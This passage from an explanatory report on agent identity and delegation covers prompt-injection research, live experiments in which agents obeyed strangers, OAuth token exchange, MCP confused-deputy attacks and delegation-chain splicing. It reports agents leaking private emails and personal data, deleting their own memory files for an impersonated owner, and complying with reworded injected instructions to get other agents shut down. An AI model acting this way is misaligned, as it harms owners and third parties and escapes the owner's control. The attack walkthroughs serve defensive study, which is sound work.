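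Companies also train models to follow such rankings. Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which instructions from different sources agreed or conflicted. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if any conflicting ones were absent. After training, it resisted more attacks, including kinds it had not been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests.

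As a further aid, Reddy and Gujral recommend wrapping text from outside the company in labels and telling the model not to follow any instructions between them. Training and labels both make the right choice more likely, whereas an operating system blocks access to a forbidden file every time, however persuasive the request.

### What agents did when strangers gave them orders

Shapira and colleagues tested whether agents keep to their owner's instructions in practice, in the live experiment where the agent Ash gave a stranger 124 email records. Four of the six agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line on their own machines. Their owners and other researchers talked to them on Discord, a chat service.

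Doug and Mira did most of what a researcher who did not own them asked, without involving their owner. The requests included listing and creating files on the server, transferring data and disclosing potentially private emails. The agents refused mainly when a request looked harmful in itself. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with the owner because the request seemed suspicious, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

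Jarvis, an agent in charge of a mailbox, showed the same weakness more clearly. The researchers had put a fictional owner's social security number, bank account and medical details into ordinary emails. When someone other than the owner asked for the social security number, Jarvis refused, but when asked for the whole emails, it sent them with all those details included. Jarvis appears to have reacted to how sensitive each request sounded. A check on authority would have blocked both requests, because the person asking had no right to the mailbox.

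The agents did give their owners' words extra weight. One researcher pressed Ash to make amends for naming people in a public post, until Ash agreed to leave the server. For over an hour, Ash kept promising to leave, but when its owner, Chris, told it to stay, it agreed at once.

An agent that rightly defers to its owner can still obey a stranger it mistakes for the owner. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, in a channel where Ash already knew them, and Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange there and accepted the name without checking the ID. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and character, changed its own name, and gave administrative access to someone new.

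Other attempts failed. One researcher tried to get an agent to spread malicious instructions to other agents by hiding them in encoded text and in an image, and by using fake configuration commands and tags that claimed special authority. The agent refused all of the more than 14 variations. In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their real owner and alleging that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both refused to believe it, but they confirmed their view by messaging the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true.

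The researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and they ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. The results are of little use for estimating the daily risk to a company that follows that advice. They are more relevant to a shared agent that uses its creator's login, because its normal work requires it to deal with people other than its owner.

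### Low attack rates and determined attackers

Prompt-injection benchmarks plant hostile text in the material an agent reads and measure how often the attack succeeds. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that at most 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks for agents that use tools, succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither is its developer's newest model. On their own, these figures would suggest that the problem is almost solved.

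The same work also introduced RedClaw-Bench, a benchmark for OpenClaw and similar agents. It targets the files that hold an agent's operating instructions, character, memory, notes on the user and skills, with 30 cases for each. On OpenClaw and a similar agent called Nanobot, attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on average on both of the benchmark's measures, "inject" and "trigger".

The low figures come from tests of two commercial coding agents and the high ones from other agents with different software around the model, so the two results don't show the same system going from 1% to 60%. The researchers also drew the new cases from attacks collected by their own automated search, so the cases don't represent what an ordinary user would encounter. But attackers also search for what works. A low score on an older benchmark is good evidence that an agent resists the attacks in that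 benchmark, but much weaker evidence that it resists attacks in text that reaches it through its memory or its skills.

Even a true attack success rate of 1% may offer little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 50% after 69 attempts and about 95% after 300, which an attacker who can email a whole company can make in a morning.

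Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker gains nothing by resending a text that a model reliably resists, and a company that notices the first hundred emails can block the rest. But an attacker can also learn from each failure. In one of the tests by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash should behave in particular ways, such as trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the instructions, sometimes using Ash's own reasons, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

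EchoLeak required the same persistence. Microsoft's filter would have caught a plainly worded injection, an ordinary link would have been removed from the answer, and the security policy would have blocked an image from an unknown site. The researchers found a way around each defence. A benchmark that tested each of those first versions once would have recorded three failed attacks.

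## How does OAuth let one party act for another, and what does the token record?

A model may serve the wrong person, so the agent's access at that moment matters, as does whether the services it calls can identify who is acting. On much of the web, OAuth determines both. The IETF, an internet standards body, gives the example of a user who lets a printing website print private pictures without giving it a password or control of the photo account. An AI agent can be given access in the same way.

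### An agent asks for access

In OAuth's terms, Alice's office agent is the client, the application that requests access. The company's file service is the resource server, which holds the data. An authorisation server logs Alice in, asks for her consent and issues the tokens.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to MCP, a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. If the file service follows it, Alice's request for the customer list works like this:

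1. The agent asks for the list without a token. The file service refuses, and its reply includes the scope the agent needs, such as "files:read", and directions to the authorisation server.
2. The agent generates a random secret and computes a hash of it, a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the secret. It then opens the authorisation server's page in Alice's browser. The request contains the agent's client ID, the scope, the service it wants to use, the hash, and the address to which the browser should return.
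3. Alice logs in on that page, so the agent never sees her password. A consent screen lists the access the agent wants, and she approves it.
4. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the agent with an authorisation code, which works once and soon expires.
5. The agent sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorisation server. The server checks that the secret matches the hash from step 2 and returns an access token.
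6. The agent attaches the token to every request it makes to the file service, which checks the token and returns the list.

The code has to pass through Alice's browser, where another program might intercept it. But a thief cannot exchange the code for a token without the secret, which never left the agent.

A token's scope limits what the agent can do with it, and its audience limits which service the agent can use it at. The audience also protects Alice from the services that receive her token. If someone broke into the file service, they would find valid tokens, but the payroll service would reject those tokens because their audience is the file service.

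An agent's scope can grow during a job. If it later needs to write a file, the file service identifies the missing scope in its reply, and the agent asks for a new token. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent should request the new scope along with everything it requested before, so that it keeps permissions it still needs. Each request may be reasonable, but by the end of a long job the agent can hold every permission it needed at any point.

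The simplest access tokens name only Alice, the person whose rights the service should check, so the service's log will also show only Alice. Many tokens also include a client ID, which identifies the application that requested the token. The client ID may not identify the agent, since one application can run many agents and Alice may also use the application directly. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) argues that the standard flows cannot treat an agent as a separate identity or ask a user to consent to that particular agent.

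### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose the file service has to fetch the customer list from a separate database. It cannot forward Alice's token, because that token's audience is the file service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines a way for the service to trade that token for one the database will accept. In the paper's example, the new token lasts one minute.

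The file service sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the person it is working for. It can add an actor token, which represents whoever will do the work, and specify the scope and audience it wants. With a subject token alone, the result is impersonation. If the service sends both, the authorisation server can issue a delegation token that names Alice and the program separately. But Jones and colleagues leave this to the server's policy, so sending an actor token does not guarantee that the new token will name the actor.

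An agent can use the same exchange. The two tokens below adapt Jones and colleagues' examples to Alice's request. Both permit the same action.

Without "act":

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "exp": 1796137200,
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "scope": "customers:read"
}
```

With "act":

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
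  "exp": 1796137200,
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "scope": "customers:read",
  "act": { "sub": "office-agent" }
}
```

Line by line, they contain:

- **iss**, the issuer: the authorisation server that created the token.
- **aud**, the audience: the file service, which is the only service that should accept it.
- **exp**, the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970: here, 3 p.m. UTC on 1 December 2026.
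- **sub**, the subject: Alice, whose rights the file service checks.
- **scope**: permission to read customer records and do nothing else.
- **act**, the actor: the office agent, which is using the token on Alice's behalf.

If the agent presents the token without "act", the file service can only record that Alice read the list. With the "act" token, it can record that the office agent read the list for Alice. That token expresses "Agent for Alice" from Lampson and colleagues' logic in a form that web services can read.

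The "act" claim is useful only if the file service reads it and writes it to the log. How precisely the claim identifies the agent also depends on how the company names its agents. If every running copy of the agent is named "office-agent", the log won't show which copy opened the file.

A related claim, "may_act", names a party that is allowed to become the actor recorded in "act". It can appear in Alice's original token, before any exchange. If it names the office agent, the authorisation server can refuse when another program presents Alice's token and asks to act for her.

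Jones and colleagues also warn that if an authorisation server accepts exchange requests from programs that do not identify themselves, anyone who steals one of Alice's tokens can trade it for others. They add that the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels Alice's original token at 14:10, a token that the agent obtained from it at 14:05 may keep working until it expires.

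### Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow

Microsoft has its own flow for a service that needs to call another service with a user's rights. Suppose Alice types her request into a chat application, which passes it to the office agent, which then calls the file service:

1. The chat application sends the agent token A, which has the agent as its audience.
2. The agent sends token A to Microsoft's identity platform, together with its own credentials, the scope it needs and a field set to "on_behalf_of".
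3. The platform checks the agent's credentials and token A. It rejects token A if the audience is anyone other than the agent.
4. The platform issues token B, which has the file service as its audience.
5. The agent calls the file service with token B and returns the result to the chat application.

Token A corresponds to the subject token in Jones and colleagues' standard, though the request format differs. This basic version has no separate actor token because the agent identifies itself with its own credentials.

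Token B carries Alice's permissions but not any roles the company has given the agent itself. Microsoft designed it this way so that users cannot use an application to reach data they could not reach themselves. With this flow, the finance director's shared budget agent would have presented a token for Alice, and the file service would have refused to open the customers' bank details.

The agent can't show Alice a consent screen in the middle of the flow, so someone must approve its access beforehand. Alice can do this when she signs in to the chat application, but an administrator can also consent for the whole company, or a service can approve particular applications in advance. In the last two cases, the agent may obtain a token in Alice's name without her ever having seen a request.

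Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes a second token for AI agents. A company creates its agents from a "blueprint", which obtains a token for the particular agent. The agent submits this token with Alice's, and Microsoft checks that the agent's token comes from the right blueprint and identifies the agent making the exchange. Microsoft puts the agent's identity in the resulting token's "azp" field and the subject's in "oid". Optional fields can mark the application as an agent identity in Microsoft's system. A service can therefore log both identities, but it must read them from Microsoft's fields rather than from "act".

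### The 2025 proposal for AI agents

Token exchange requires the agent to already have a token representing the user. Jones and colleagues do not specify how the agent gets that token, or how the user agrees to this particular agent. In August 2025, Senarath and Dissanayaka of the software company WSO2 tried to specify both by adding two fields to the ordinary authorisation-code flow.

One parameter, "requested_actor", identifies the agent that wants to act for Alice. The application includes it when it sends her to the authorisation server. The server checks that it recognises the agent, and the consent screen should show Alice the application, the agent and the scopes. If she agrees, the server issues a code tied to her, the application and that agent.

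The other is "actor_token", which the application sends with the code when it asks for an access token. It proves the agent's identity. The authorisation server checks that the actor token is valid and belongs to the agent Alice approved, so an application cannot get her consent for a calendar assistant and then give the access to another agent. The access token must contain an "act" claim, which in the draft's example names "actor-finance-v1", acting for "user-456" through an application with its own ID.

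Alice approves a named agent with a set of scopes, not each action, so an agent with permission to write to her calendar could add a meeting or delete every meeting. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft is also weak on consent, because it says only that the server "MAY" display a consent screen and that the screen "SHOULD" identify the agent. The draft also leaves out how an agent obtains and protects its actor token, though the whole scheme depends on it.

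Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft was an individual proposal that the OAuth working group had never adopted, and it expired in February 2026. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, so this does not mean the IETF rejected it.

Nothing has clearly taken its place. At a working group meeting on 1 June, George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Fletcher had used Claude to find and sort the drafts because there were too many for one person to read. Seven dealt with how delegation should work. Fletcher thought representing agents required more than "sub" and "act", but Bjorn Hjelm said people were proposing solutions without having agreed on the problem. Dick Hardt argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation and described a separate protocol, AAuth, which had three deployments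 at the time.

The proposals differ in how much they would change:

- Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply existing standards to agents and propose no new protocol.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would make different kinds of token represent actors in the same way, since current systems use "act" inconsistently.
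- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, find fundamental mismatches between OAuth and what agents need, and call for new extensions.

One related draft has working-group status. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) uses token exchange to let an application reach another company's service through the identity provider that both already trust. This would let a company manage such connections centrally, but it is not a general way to delegate to agents.

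The IETF's draft of a new charter for the group lists "Complex Delegation" by automated agents as a topic. Meetings on related questions continued into the autumn. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, stresses that discussing a proposal does not make it a standard. A company deploying agents now must therefore choose among existing mechanisms, vendors' own versions and unfinished drafts.

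### One client ID for many clients

OAuth can itself create confused deputies. An MCP proxy connects agents to an outside service, such as an online calendar. The calendar service may not let new clients register automatically, so the proxy registers once and uses the same client ID for everyone. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. Alice connects her agent to the calendar through the proxy. She approves the proxy's access, and the calendar's authorisation server stores a cookie in her browser to remember her approval.
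2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives the attacker's own address as the place to send authorisation codes, and sends Alice a link that starts the authorisation flow.
3. Alice clicks the link. The proxy sends her browser to the calendar's authorisation server with the usual client ID. The server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy issues an authorisation code for the attacker's client and sends it to the attacker's address.
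5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now reach Alice's calendar through the proxy.

The proxy is the confused deputy because it serves the attacker's client using the approval Alice gave for her own agent. The calendar's server cannot detect the mistake, since both requests carry the proxy's client ID. AWS had the same problem when Example Corp used one customer's role to serve another customer, and the remedy is similar.

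Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires such a proxy to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding the request. The consent page must name the client, list the scopes and show the return address where the tokens will be sent. The proxy must also remember which clients each user has approved and reject any return address that does not exactly match the registered one.

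The July 2026 revision of MCP also discourages the automatic registration that this attack relies on, in favour of client IDs that are web addresses, from which an authorisation server can fetch a description of the client. This makes it harder for strangers to appear under a shared identity, but a malicious program on Alice's computer can still pose as a legitimate client. The consent page also protects Alice only if she notices that she did not ask for what it describes.

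### Tokens sent to the wrong service

In a related mistake, an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. Suppose Alice's agent gives the MCP server a token for the calendar, and the server passes it on unchanged. The token is valid, so the calendar returns her appointments. This is convenient for developers because they need only one token for the whole request.

Passing the token through also lets anyone with a stolen calendar token use the MCP server as a relay. The MCP server may be unable to read the token, in which case it cannot tell its clients apart. The calendar's log may show the request as coming from another source instead of the MCP server that sent it. The Model Context Protocol's guidance bans the practice partly because it damages audit trails in this way.

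The Model Context Protocol (MCP) currently requires a client to specify which MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the server then calls the calendar, it must use a separate token from the calendar's own authorisation server. These rules stop a token from being used with services Alice did not intend it for.

But the rule does not ensure that the new token represents Alice. An MCP server could obtain one powerful calendar account for itself and use it for every request without forwarding anyone's token. The calendar would then check the server's rights no matter who was asking, just as Tymshare's operating system did with the compiler's licence. Token exchange could preserve Alice's identity here. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) noted in May that developers had an open request for MCP to support it explicitly, and that companies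 were improvising in the meantime. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), written shortly before the July revision, found that agent identity, delegation and audit remained outside the specification.

### One agent's login, used for another

Some platforms manage OAuth for the agents that developers build on them. A central "token manager" stores the tokens, and each agent refers to a stored connection when it needs a token. Each connection should belong to one user, one agent and one tool. *Back to the Future*, a presentation by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, showed how attackers could break each of these links. It reported 16 vulnerable instances across Microsoft's services and other products. Nine let a malicious agent attack another agent's users, and seven let one user attack another user of the same agent.

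The simplest attack between agents again uses a shared client ID. Alice lets one agent on the platform use her Dropbox account. The attacker builds a second agent on the same platform and gets Alice to open a link that requests the same access. The request carries the platform's client ID, which Alice has already approved, so Dropbox may grant it without asking her. Luo and colleagues recommend giving every outside developer's agent its own client ID.

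Another attack worked in Copilot Studio even though the victim's agent accepted only people from the victim's organisation. The attacker built an agent whose login used servers the attacker controlled. The victim clicked a link that started this login, and the attacker's server redirected the browser to the genuine login for the victim's agent. The genuine server then returned an authorisation code to an address that both agents shared. Microsoft's token manager treated the code as part of the attacker's login and sent it to the attacker's server. The attacker could then log in to the victim's agent as the victim and access the data and tools connected to it.

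Microsoft has fixed this flaw, but several other products still had similar ones when Luo and colleagues gave their talk. The researchers propose giving each combination of agent and tool its own return address, which the token manager checks when a code arrives.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a different check against codes going to the wrong server. Before the client sends Alice to log in, it records which authorisation server the code should come from. When the code arrives, the client compares that record with the issuer named in the response and discards the code if they differ. In the Copilot Studio attack, a check like this would have shown that the code came from the genuine server and did not belong to the attacker's login. But MCP does not yet require servers to include the issuer in their responses. If a server neither includes it nor advertises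 that it will, the client continues without the check.

In the attacks between users, the attacker starts a login and sends Alice the link. She completes it, and the token manager attaches her token to the attacker's connection. To prevent this, the platform must confirm that the person who finishes the login is the one who started it. A website can do this by sending the browser back to the agent's own page, where Alice is logged in. But Luo and colleagues found two cases in Microsoft's products where an attacker could change where the browser was sent and receive the code instead. Confirming the user is harder in messaging apps because a browser cannot easily return Alice to her conversation with an agent, so Copilot Studio has her copy a PIN into the chat.

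Under MCP's guidance, a proxy uses a random value to link the start of a login to its end. The proxy stores the value in Alice's browser session only after she has consented, checks it when she returns, and then deletes it. If the attacker starts the login and Alice finishes it, her browser does not have the right value, so the proxy rejects the login. Luo and colleagues warned that a proposal for connecting MCP servers to further tools could be open to the same attack. Arcade, which developed the proposal, revised it after they reported the problem.

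Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the July revision as turning lessons from confused-deputy failures into firm requirements. These requirements apply only to systems that use MCP's authorisation, which remains optional, and only to servers that agents reach over the web. An MCP server that runs on Alice's computer and talks to the agent directly should instead take its credentials from the environment, meaning whatever keys the computer's settings supply. If one of those is Alice's personal key, the service that receives it may again be unable to tell the agent from Alice.

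## What happens to authority when one agent passes work to another?

An agent that plans a trip may leave the booking to another agent, which then calls a payment service. At each step of this delegation chain, authority should narrow to what the next job needs, a principle known as attenuation. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth tokens suit such chains badly. A token's contents can't change once a server has issued it, but agents often discover only during the job which helpers and actions they need.

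### One trip, three hops

Suppose Alice lets a planning agent spend $500 on a trip. The planning agent lets a booking agent spend $300 of that on the hotel, and the booking agent asks a payment service to pay $180.

| Hop | Subject | Actor | Scope | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice to planning agent | Alice | Planning agent | Book and pay for a trip | $500 |
| Planning agent to booking agent | Alice | Booking agent | Book and pay for a hotel | $300 |
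| Booking agent to payment service | Alice | Booking agent | Make one hotel payment | $180 |

The subject is always Alice because every agent in the chain uses her authority. The booking agent is still the actor at the last hop because the payment service only receives the request. The payment service would become the actor if it then called a bank for her.

The agents can still overspend even though each limit is smaller than the one before. Suppose the planning agent also gives a flight agent $300. Both limits are below $500, so each would pass a check on its own, but together the two agents can spend $600. The limits an agent hands out, plus whatever it spends itself, must therefore total no more than its own limit.

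The planning agent could do this calculation itself and give the flight agent only $200. Alice would then depend on a language model to track her spending, and the flight agent might run short while the booking agent had money left over. Alternatively, a server outside the agents can keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take the total above $500.

Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks budgets in this way. Its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time. Otherwise, if two $300 payments arrived together, it could check both against the same available $500 and approve both. The server also has to recognise retries. If the reply to a $180 payment gets lost and the booking agent sends the request again, the server has to treat it as the same payment.

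### What nested "act" claims record

To pay for the hotel, the booking agent exchanges the token it received for one that the payment service will accept. The authorisation server can record both agents by putting one "act" claim inside another:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "scope": "hotel:pay",
  "limit": "180 USD",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
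    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

The "limit" field is invented for this example, because OAuth scopes are plain labels and an amount needs its own field. The outermost "act" identifies the current actor, and the innermost identifies the earliest.

Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The payment service may log that the planning agent was involved, but it must not approve or refuse the payment for that reason.

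A company might well want to refuse requests that have passed through an agent it distrusts, but the payment service has little basis for relying on the earlier names in the list. As McGuinness explains in the OAuth Actor Profile, only the signature of the server that issued the latest token protects the whole list. The payment service can verify that this server signed the list, but it has to trust that the server copied earlier entries faithfully, and that earlier servers identified the agents correctly and checked that they were allowed to pass the work on.

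The nested claims also contain only identities. The standard by Jones and colleagues omits expiry times and audiences from them and has no field there for the earlier limits of $500 and $300. The payment service therefore cannot check from this token whether $180 was within the booking agent's limit.

### How an agent could falsify the chain

An authorisation server can be tricked into signing a false history. In early 2026, Chiradeep (2026) described such an attack, "delegation chain splicing", on the OAuth working group's mailing list. In the trip example, it would work like this:

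1. The booking agent properly holds a token for Alice.
2. It also has an actor token for a car-hire agent, which it obtained during an unrelated job.
3. It sends both to the authorisation server, with Alice's as the subject token.
4. The server finds that each token is valid but does not check that they belong together. It issues a new token in which the car-hire agent is acting for Alice.

Alice never gave the car-hire agent any work, but the new token has a genuine signature.

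The server can prevent this by comparing the subject token's audience with the identity in the actor token. If Alice's token is meant for the booking agent, the server rejects it when it arrives with the car-hire agent's actor token. But a dishonest booking agent could ask for a token meant for the car-hire agent, and the audience would then match the actor's identity. So the server must also check whether the booking agent may pass Alice's work to the car-hire agent. Chiradeep recommends enforcing "may_act", or an equivalent policy, as well as the audience check.

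Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that accepting an exchange is a risk decision for each server, and doubted that one rule could suit them all. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal for AI agents, objected to listing every permitted agent in advance, because an agent may discover its helpers only while working. Dissanayaka's team was considering having the server approve each helper when it is needed. This would add a request at every hop, and a server outage would stop all delegation.

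Chiradeep accepted that the harder cases depend on the deployment, and mainly asked for the standards to name the attacks so that developers would consider them. Chiradeep knew of no mainstream authorisation server that checked the integrity of a chain. No real case of splicing emerged from the discussion. Chiradeep had cited a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's identity system, but Lombardo pointed out that it came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer's data the request was for.

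### Preserving and signing the history

The Actor Profile gives servers common rules for building the list of actors. Each entry contains the actor's name and the issuer under which that name has meaning, so a service won't confuse two companies' agents that are both called "booking-agent". A server that adds an actor must nest the earlier list, unchanged, inside the new entry. If the resulting list is longer than the server allows, the server must refuse the request.

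These rules keep honest servers from losing part of the history, but a dishonest server can still invent it. McGuinness also recommends that services check the subject and current actor as a pair, as Abadi and colleagues' file server could. Under the profile, each server sets its own rules for reducing scope.

*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) adds separate evidence for each hop. When a server adds an actor, it signs a receipt that names the subject and that actor. Later servers must pass the receipt on unchanged. Each new receipt contains a hash of the previous one, which no longer matches if the previous receipt is changed. If the payment service trusts both servers, it can then verify which one added the planning agent and which added the booking agent.

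The receipts do not prove that the current scope, audience or expiry time applied at the earlier hops. Servers issue the receipts themselves, so a server that fails to detect splicing would sign a genuine receipt for a delegation that never happened. Receipts make it harder to alter the record of delegations later, but the server still has to check each delegation when it occurs.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival design with six versions. The versions differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether actors only declare it or recipients can verify it.

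### Within one organisation and between two

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) covers services inside one trust domain, such as the payment company's own systems. When the booking agent's request arrives, the company exchanges the outside token for a transaction token that lasts a few minutes at most. The company's token service sets the scope and can add details such as the hotel's name and the $180. Every internal service then passes the token on unmodified. A compromised service cannot change $180 to $1,800 because the signature would no longer match.

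The last service in the chain therefore receives the same authority as the first. The token identifies the service that requested it, but not the others that handled it. A thief could also reuse the token until it expires, unless each service records the transaction numbers it has seen. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a version of these tokens for AI agents.

The Identity Assertion grant carries a request between organisations. Suppose the booking agent belongs to Alice's employer, and the payment company already uses the employer's identity provider to log Alice in. The identity provider signs a grant addressed to the payment company's authorisation server. That server finds Alice's account, decides what scope to allow and issues its own access token. Alice does not have to approve anything at the payment company. Parecki and colleagues write that the identity provider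 decides whether to broker the connection, while the payment company keeps control of its own tokens.

The grant does not specify how to represent the agents involved. McGuinness notes that a request for the grant may include an actor token, but that the rules for checking the token and recording the actor are left to extensions such as the Actor Profile. In McGuinness's example of a business trip, an Identity Assertion grant carries the request to a travel company, and a transaction token carries it between the company's internal services. Both contain "act" claims that follow the Actor Profile.

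### Narrowing a credential without asking a server

Macaroons, a type of credential introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions offline. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a tag. Without the key, nobody can compute the tag, and the tag does not reveal the key.

Suppose the payment service issues a macaroon for Alice's $500 grant. It has a secret key k and computes the tag t₀ = HMAC(k, grant). The planning agent receives the grant and t₀. To add the restriction c₁, "at most $300", it computes:

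t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁)

The delegating agent gives the booking agent the grant, the $300 restriction (c₁) and its tag (t₁), but keeps the earlier tag, t₀. The booking agent can add "at most $180" in the same way, using t₁ as the key, but it cannot remove the $300 restriction because that would require t₀. The payment service starts from the key k, recomputes every tag and checks that the payment meets all the restrictions.

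Authority can therefore only shrink as the macaroon passes from one agent to the next. But the planning agent can make two copies with a $300 restriction on each, so someone must track the total spent. The booking agent cannot verify the macaroon it receives because it does not have the key k. Basic macaroons also work for whoever holds them and do not record who passed them on.

Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that uses macaroons for agents and selects the scope based on the meaning of the task. They point out that selecting the scope may depend on a model, while the cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding it. If the model gives the booking agent too much authority at the start, the macaroon will still permit it.

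| Mechanism | Who can verify what | Can authority only shrink? | Standards status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Profile | The recipient can verify that the latest issuer vouched for the list of actors. | Depends on each server's policy | Individual draft from April 2026, with a stated expiry date of 1 November |
| Signed receipts | The recipient can verify which trusted server added each actor that has a receipt. | Not guaranteed, since receipts do not record scope | Individual experimental draft from April 2026, with a stated expiry date of 29 October |
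| Transaction Tokens | Every service in the trust domain can verify the subject, scope and transaction details. | Stays the same after the token is issued | Working-group draft. The group had reached consensus by August 2026 and planned to submit it for approval in December. |
| Identity Assertion grant | The other organisation's authorisation server can verify that the identity provider vouched for the user. | Depends on that server's policy | Working-group draft from May 2026, with a stated expiry date of 22 November |
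| Macaroons | Anyone with the secret key can verify the grant and its restrictions. | Yes for each copy, but not for the total across copies | Research design, not an IETF standard |

The Identity Assertion grant builds on a more general method that is further along in standardization. According to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), the IETF had approved the general method by June, and it was waiting for publication.

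### When Alice withdraws her consent

If Alice cancels the trip, every agent whose authority came only from her should lose it. Tokens that agents have already obtained by exchange may still work until they expire, but McGuinness recommends that the authorisation server refuse to issue new ones once it has been notified of the cancellation. A payment service can also check with the server that a token is still valid before paying, though this requires an extra request.

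Some agents also hold a refresh token, which lets them obtain new access tokens without presenting Alice's original token again. Chiradeep points out that, unless the server checks at each refresh that Alice still consents, an agent could keep renewing its access after she has withdrawn her consent.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests estimating how many operations an agent can perform before the withdrawal of its authority takes effect. If the agent performs v operations a minute, the tokens that give it authority last TTL minutes, and notice of the withdrawal takes δ minutes to arrive, the estimate is v(TTL + δ). An agent that makes two payments a minute with ten-minute tokens and a one-minute delay could make 22 more payments. A limit on total spending would still apply, but cancelling the tokens would not reverse payments already made.

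It can also be unclear which agents should lose access. Suppose a company travel account pays for the trip, and the events team has separately allowed the booking agent to use that account. Cutting off the booking agent's access when Alice cancels would interrupt the events team's work.

Liu and colleagues represent the delegations as a graph G, with an arrow from each party to every agent it authorises. The graph starts from trusted roots, such as Alice and the events team, and reach(G) is the set of everyone that can be reached from a root by following the arrows. Withdrawing a delegation e should remove this set of agents:

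T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

An agent loses access when a withdrawal leaves it with no path from a root. When Alice withdraws her permission, the planning agent loses its only path. The booking agent still has one through the events team, so it keeps its access to the account.

Simpler methods cut off too many agents or too few. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation would also cut off the booking agent, while cancelling only the agents within Alice's company would miss helpers at other companies. Withdrawals made at the same time also have to be considered together. If Alice and the events team both withdraw, the booking agent should lose access, but a system that calculates each withdrawal separately would leave it active because each calculation still includes the other path. In tests on random graphs, combining separate calculations missed at least one agent in about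 21% of cases.

Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for AI agents. They used 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of which contained an agent with more than one source of authority. Across 1,960 withdrawals, cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation removed the right set of agents 35.7% of the time. Cancelling only within one organisation did so 49.0% of the time. VERA removed the right set every time, but only according to its own definition of that set. The researchers chose the workflows, so the results show how the simpler methods fail, but not how often they would fail in ordinary companies.

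VERA lets a service check the result from signed evidence, without contacting a central server. With 2,000 agents, this took just under half a second. But VERA does not notify services when authority is withdrawn, so a service that doesn't get that notice some other way will continue to accept the old authority.

The formula also treats any one surviving grant as enough. This makes sense for access to the travel account, but not for Alice's hotel. If the booking agent used the events team's permission to finish paying for her cancelled trip, it would be a confused deputy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority needs a different rule when it is tied to a particular path or requires several approvals.

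Cancelling access may not stop work that is already under way either. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan. To cancel Alice's trip properly, the system also has to find and stop any payment the booking agent has queued for her, while letting the events team's payments go through.

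## What would it take to bind an identity to an agent?

To bind an identity to an agent, the operator has to decide what the agent's name refers to and then make it hard for anything else to use that name. Someone who wants to stop the payment queued for Alice without blocking the events team's payments has to find the right copy of the booking agent. The tokens for her trip identify it only as "booking-agent", and its operator may run dozens of copies under that name.

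### What an agent's name refers to

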